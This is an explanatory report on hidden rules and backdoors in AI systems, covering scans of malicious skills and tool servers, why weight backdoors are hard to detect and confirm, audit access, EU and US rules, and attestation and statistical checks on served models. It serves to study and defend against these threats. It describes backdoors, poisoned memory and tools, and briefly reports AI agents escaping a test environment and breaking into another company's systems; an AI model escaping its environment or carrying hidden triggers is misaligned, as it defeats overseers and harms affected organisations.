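|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 MCP servers | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities | No separate count |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 13.4% with at least one critical issue | 76, or 1.9% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills | No separate count | 341, or 11.9% |

Snyk's two figures for the same sample differ by a factor of seven, so quoting the larger one as the share of malicious skills is a serious exaggeration. The gap between 1.9% and 11.9% may reflect the different registries and methods. It also depends heavily on a single campaign, to which Koi Security attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found. The number of malicious files is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and a registry's rate of malicious skills can change a lot in a day when somebody uploads or deletes a batch.

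Many of the skills in that campaign contained instructions for users to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually a program for stealing passwords. The harm started when the user installed the program, whether or not the model misbehaved. Matsuoka treats malware in a package as a separate mechanism from a rule in a tool description or a skill because investigators need different evidence for each, although both can cause the same loss of data. None of the three scans counts hidden conditional rules, so the share of tools and skills that contain one remains unknown.

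### No confirmed backdoor in a released model's weights

Matsuoka reviewed sources published up to August 5, 2026, looking for an attack in which a dormant implant later caused destructive actions across many agents. No public source documented an attack that completed every stage. Individual stages had occurred, including worms that spread through software packages and destructive instructions that reached users through a trusted supplier. Matsuoka refuses to count these incidents as a single observed campaign, because success at each stage in different systems doesn't show that anyone has combined the stages.

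No public forensic investigation has confirmed that someone secretly planted a learned backdoor in the weights of a released language model. The known backdoors in weights come from experiments, from puzzles such as Jane Street's, or from developers who disclosed them, as with the harmless triggers in Gaperon. Düzgün reported malicious model files, but those used altered chat templates. The November complaints about Claude aren't a confirmed case either, because nobody has published evidence that its weights contain a rule for sabotage.

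Matsuoka grades evidence by what it establishes, using three levels: controlled experiments, suspicious behavior in a real system with no established intent, and confirmed real-world compromises. The DeepSeek-R1 result fits the second level. Matsuoka also warns against treating a developer's nationality as evidence of a backdoor. The warning is relevant here because readers could easily infer intent from the political triggers CrowdStrike reported.

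The record probably understates implants in weights relative to implants elsewhere. If $N_k$ implants exist in placement $k$, and each has a chance $d_k$ of somebody finding and confirming it, the expected number of confirmed cases is

$$C_k = N_k\, d_k$$

Suppose tool packages and model weights contained equal numbers of implants, but investigators confirmed half of those in packages and 1% of those in weights. The public record would then contain 50 times as many cases in packages as in weights. If each implant in weights had a 1% chance of being confirmed, released weights could contain 300 implants and there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody had confirmed any. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real chances, but they show that when detection is poor, a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that implants are absent.

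Hidden triggers are probably much easier to detect in documents and code than in weights. People discovered the Fable rule by reading a document, and the implants in Amazon Q and postmark-mcp left readable changes in code. Package registries keep old versions that are easy to compare, and security companies scan new ones daily. With weights, an investigator usually has to find the trigger first, and the entrants in Jane Street's challenge mostly failed at that even though they knew a backdoor was there.

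It is also hard to confirm that somebody planted a backdoor in a model's weights. Malicious code has an obvious purpose and can often be traced to an author's account, but a conditional behavior in weights can be a side effect of ordinary training. Showing that it was planted may require training data that only the developer has. A real backdoor could therefore end up like the DeepSeek-R1 result, where the effect is documented without proof of its origin.

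But the difference may also be partly real. Planting text in a skill or a web link takes almost no effort, and the attacker can change it the next day. Planting a subtle rule in weights can take many training examples, as Lamerton and Roger found, and the attacker must also get the altered model or the poisoned data into use. Someone who wants passwords has little reason to do this while easier methods work. It makes much more sense for an attacker who wants a rule to stay in place for years in a product whose prompts and tools other people control, and that attacker would also be the hardest to catch.

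## Who can inspect which part: audit practice and rules

Hidden rules in weights are hard to find even with access to the weights, which most people who rely on an AI product don't have. These people may have better access to other parts of the system. The table shows who can usually inspect each part when a company builds a product on another company's model, although contracts and product designs vary.

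"Read" means seeing the stored content, "change" means altering it, "log" means recording what the system used in a live request, and "verify" means comparing the content with a trusted copy. A hosting platform is a site, such as Hugging Face, that distributes model files, tools or skills.

| Placement | Model provider | Deploying company | User | Outside auditor | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
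| Weights of a closed model | All four | None | None | Read, if the provider agrees | None |
| Weights of an open model run locally | Read and verify the published copy | All four | Read the published copy | Read and verify the published copy | Read, change and verify the published copy |
| System prompt | Log it if the model is closed; add text of its own | All four, for its own text | Usually none | Read, if the company agrees | None |
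| Chat template | All four if the model is closed | All four if the model is open | Read if the model is open | Read if the model is open | Read, change and verify if the model is open |
| Retrieval corpus | Log passages sent to a closed model | All four | Sometimes read cited passages | Read, if the company agrees | None |
| Tool definition | Log text sent to a closed model | Read, log and verify; change its own tools | Often read a short label | Read public tools; others with permission | Read and verify the packages it lists |
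| Agent memory | Log notes sent to a closed model | All four | Often read and delete notes | Read, if the company and users agree | None |

A company that runs open weights on its own machines can hash them, read the chat template, record activations and test the model on the hardware it uses. Outsiders can do much of this with the published copy, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, but they can't see whether the company has altered its copy.

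With a closed model, the customer sends text and gets text back. The provider can change the weights, the template or its own added instructions between two requests, and the customer has no copies of these to compare. The original limits in Claude Fable 5 were in this provider-controlled part of the system.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) ranks auditors by a single level of access, from internal teams with white-box access at the top to users with black-box access at the bottom. One ranking is not enough for hidden triggers, because a user may be the only person who can tell whether a note in an agent's memory is genuine, while the provider's safety team may never see it.

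Even with a provider's permission, outside investigators may be able to inspect very little. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under those terms, they could hardly have searched for a trigger.

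### Audits that look beyond the model

In August 2026 Davis and colleagues published a review of what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together. The aviation industry has had similar audits since the 1960s. The reviewers started with 4,259 documents about AI audits and kept 58.

They sorted the audits by what they connect:

- the components of one system, such as the data and the model
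- a system and the people or organization using it
- two or more AI systems, such as a general-purpose model and a medical tool built on it

The review lists system prompts among the links between a model's output and its user. Of the documents reviewed, 88% covered data or other inputs, 67% the model and 52% the setting where people use the system. Only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. About two thirds proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one.

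Even these audits often measured the model. Technical performance was the most common quality they assessed, at 69%. One study was presented as an audit of systems that classify skin cancer, but it measured only the models' accuracy. The review identified three qualities specific to integration: whether parts are compatible, whether anything needed is missing, and who has the authority to decide. Each appeared in about 10% of the documents or fewer.

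Access determined much of the audits' design. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter described a role for outside vendors. A team auditing a hiring platform examined only one product because it couldn't get access to the others. An audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca found that reliance on vendors' models and data limited what the company and its auditors could check. By contrast, an international audit program for medical devices gives regulators full access, so trade secrets don't have to rule out inspection.

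The review's database searches date from November 2024. Most of the experiments on agent memory and tool definitions came later, so the review can't show how often auditors check these parts today.

### Wider audits and deeper audits

Davis and colleagues argue that audits centered on the model are insufficient. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) seems to conflict with this, because it calls for giving auditors deeper access to the model.

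Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests fall short partly because a system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, and ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, finetune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and study its activations. In their example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics, black-box tests can only collect examples of flattery or its absence. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat the two groups differently.

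The same reasoning would apply to a trigger based on the type of user, although it requires a good classifier. AuditBench later found that access to a model's internals helped with some planted behaviors but not others.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, documentation, training data and deployment details. They point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study an input or output filter separately from the model. This is close to what Davis and colleagues want from an integration audit, and both groups object to judging a whole system from one narrow view of it.

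What neither position solves is that an auditor needs the developer's permission to see the weights and the customer's permission to see the documents.

Unlike a laboratory test of the weights, a black-box test through the live interface includes the provider's filters and added instructions, even if the auditor doesn't know they exist. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit because it shows how the system behaves. However, the results describe only the setup the auditor queried, so they would not cover another customer's memory or a rule that applies only to certain accounts.

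Providers object to deeper access mainly because somebody could steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their methods on the provider's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. An auditor could read system prompts and memory records under similar conditions, though users' privacy would need separate protection.

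### When data and computing can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: the depth of access $\ell$ to the audited model, the number of queries $n$, and the auditor's computing capacity $p$, measured by its number of parameters. For each combination, they recorded the best audit quality $P(\ell, n, p)$ among the designs they tried. They then looked for combinations with equal quality:

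$$P(\ell, n, p) = \text{constant}$$

If an audit with deep access and few queries scores the same as one with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries or queries for access.

The team ran this experiment on three tasks. For the last two, the table gives AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Audited models | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
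| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 for all but the smaller auditors |
| Detect when a developer returns the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose by about 0.19 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries, but not with the final prediction alone |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first layer of activations added 0.13; later ones added at most 0.01 each | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them |

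More data and computing worked well for the fairness task because a gap in average predictions can be measured from the outputs. They couldn't replace access in the second task because the simulated developer chose plausible false answers. An auditor who saw only final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

Lie detection was in between. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations. Having 30 times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing access, and for one of the four models it did so completely. With both the larger dataset and the activations, the score rose to 0.98.

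But the auditors had learned from labeled examples of the lies they were looking for. On new types of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For some types, deeper access made the results worse. Someone searching for an unknown trigger is in a similar position because they can't get labeled examples of it.

Goyal and colleagues didn't test hidden triggers, and their scale of access covers only the model's outputs and activations. They suggest extending the method to training data, weights and deployment logs. For a rule stored in the system's memory for one customer, the extended method would probably show that access matters far more than extra queries. An auditor might read the memory in an hour, but would never find the rule by querying a copy of the system without that memory.

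### What the rules and standards cover

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A company can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that it meets the Act's obligations for models. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

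The safety chapter applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems". It calls for them to consider the surrounding software and system architecture, as far as they can foresee it, when they assess risks. It also suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, which is directly relevant to rules in the weights. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix requires independent outside evaluations unless the model is demonstrably similar in safety to one that already complies or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator.

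The code therefore covers prompts and tools only as part of the model's expected surroundings. It doesn't require a travel company to check its assistant's memory. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the documentation requirement also applies to each model. The Commission has been able to request information and demand access to models since August 2, 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

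Other parts of the Act do apply to systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that such rules don't specify how to audit for these properties. They derived 43 audit requirements from 74 publications, then surveyed 128 practitioners. In response to the practitioners' comments, they added a requirement on external components and supply-chain dependencies. This requirement is relevant to hidden triggers because an outsider can introduce one through a tool or a downloaded model.

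Davis and colleagues cite an analysis that found only two direct obligations for providers of general-purpose systems that aren't high-risk. Providers must mark outputs as artificially generated and cooperate with the authorities. Neither obligation would reveal a hidden rule before an investigation began.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose internal auditors who report to the board. They expect audits of models to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. They expect audits of surrounding controls, such as logging, to last longer. For hidden triggers, an audit of the model can last longer than an audit of what surrounds it, because the result of a weight audit applies for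 as long as the weights stay the same, while one new note can make a memory audit out of date.

The most relevant US federal rule concerns procurement. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers the language models that agencies buy. It implements an executive order that forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This comes close to a ban on hidden political rules anywhere in the system.

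The disclosure requirements are weaker. At a minimum, agencies must request a usage policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For uses that need more scrutiny, they may also ask about:

- system prompts and the types of output that filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes made by a reseller, including its own prompts, classifiers and finetuning

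The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It doesn't name retrieval corpora, tool definitions or agent memory, although agencies could ask about them because it refers to "system" documentation. It also exempts national security systems. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness here because a vendor that has hidden a rule is unlikely to disclose it.

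NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and recommends qualities such as security and resilience without prescribing an audit procedure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a more specific NIST report that divides the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories. One category is operations, which includes data pipelines and logs and so extends well beyond the model.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, names more of the individual parts. Its list for language-model applications includes prompt injection, poisoned data and models, and weaknesses in retrieval. Its list for agents includes poisoned memory and compromised tools. Both lists are advice, so a company can adopt them without letting outsiders check the result.

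A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product, ideally with versions and hashes. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models and datasets. A company could also list its system prompt, chat template and tool definitions. That would help an investigator find every product containing a bad component, but a correct hash does not show that a model is free of backdoors. Agent memory fits the format poorly because its contents change often. The inventory could record which memory software the agent uses and who can write to the memory, but little about its current contents.

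### Is the audited system the one being served?

An audit is of little use to customers if the provider serves them a different model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of a model's behavior can't establish whether the provider is serving the expected version. Outsiders can check in several ways, but each has gaps.

A publisher can sign a model file, but as with a signed tool definition, the signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the file when it was signed. It also doesn't help a customer of a remote service, who can't see which file the server loaded.

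Hardware attestation can show what a remote server has loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that some processors can run software in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't read. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The result is only as reliable as the chip's design, the manufacturer and the list of expected values.

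*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. The auditor and the provider load the model, the audit program and the test data into the isolated area, run the tests there, and publish a signed result. Users can later confirm that they are using the model that passed.

This links the audit to the service, but it doesn't make the audit better at finding triggers. If the fingerprint covers only the weights and the program that runs them, a system prompt or memory note arrives afterwards as ordinary input, and the report is the same whether or not that input contains a hidden rule. Providers could include the system prompt and chat template in the fingerprint, but covering an agent's memory would require a new fingerprint every time the memory changed.

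*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that a machine is running certain code from proof that a certain model produced a certain answer. SVIP, a method that aims to provide the second kind of proof, requires the provider to return some of the model's internal states. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that SVIP only addresses providers who substitute a cheaper model.

### Testing the served model from its answers

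If a provider offers no proof of which model it is running, outsiders can look for statistical signs that it has substituted another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several such tests and found substitution difficult to detect from inputs and outputs. A provider may swap the model for only some requests, or use the real one when it recognizes a benchmark.

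A newer test by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, works if the auditor has the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses the local copy to score how surprising each answer is:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

$s_t$ measures how unlikely token $t$ is under the local model, $H_t$ is its expected value at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. $T$ is the sampling temperature. Honest providers use different temperatures, so the method chooses the $T$ that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, the method flags the provider.

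The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary services offering two open models. When another model generated 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when it generated a quarter of the answers.

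A copy with a planted backdoor could be even harder to distinguish from the original, because it may answer ordinary prompts almost identically. If none of the 200 prompts contains the trigger, the test has very little to detect. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model such as Claude.

The test can react to a system prompt, though. One service openly adds its own, and the test flagged that service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the legitimate configurations included a default system prompt. An auditor could cite such an alarm when asking for the prompt, but the alarm alone wouldn't show whether a harmless instruction, a hidden rule or a different model caused it.

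| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | The file and the publisher's public key | The publisher signed this exact file | Whether it contains a backdoor, and whether a remote server uses it |
| Hardware attestation | A signed report and the expected fingerprint | The measured code and data are loaded on the machine | Whether they are safe, and what anyone adds later |
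| Statistical test | The claimed model's weights and a few hundred answers | The answers are unusual for that model | The cause of the difference, and rules whose triggers didn't appear |

An outsider could combine these checks, for example by requiring attestation for the weights, template and system prompt and inspecting the customer's documents, tools and memory separately. Attestation would keep the provider from changing the attested parts unnoticed, but someone at the deploying company would still have to give the outsider access to the rest.
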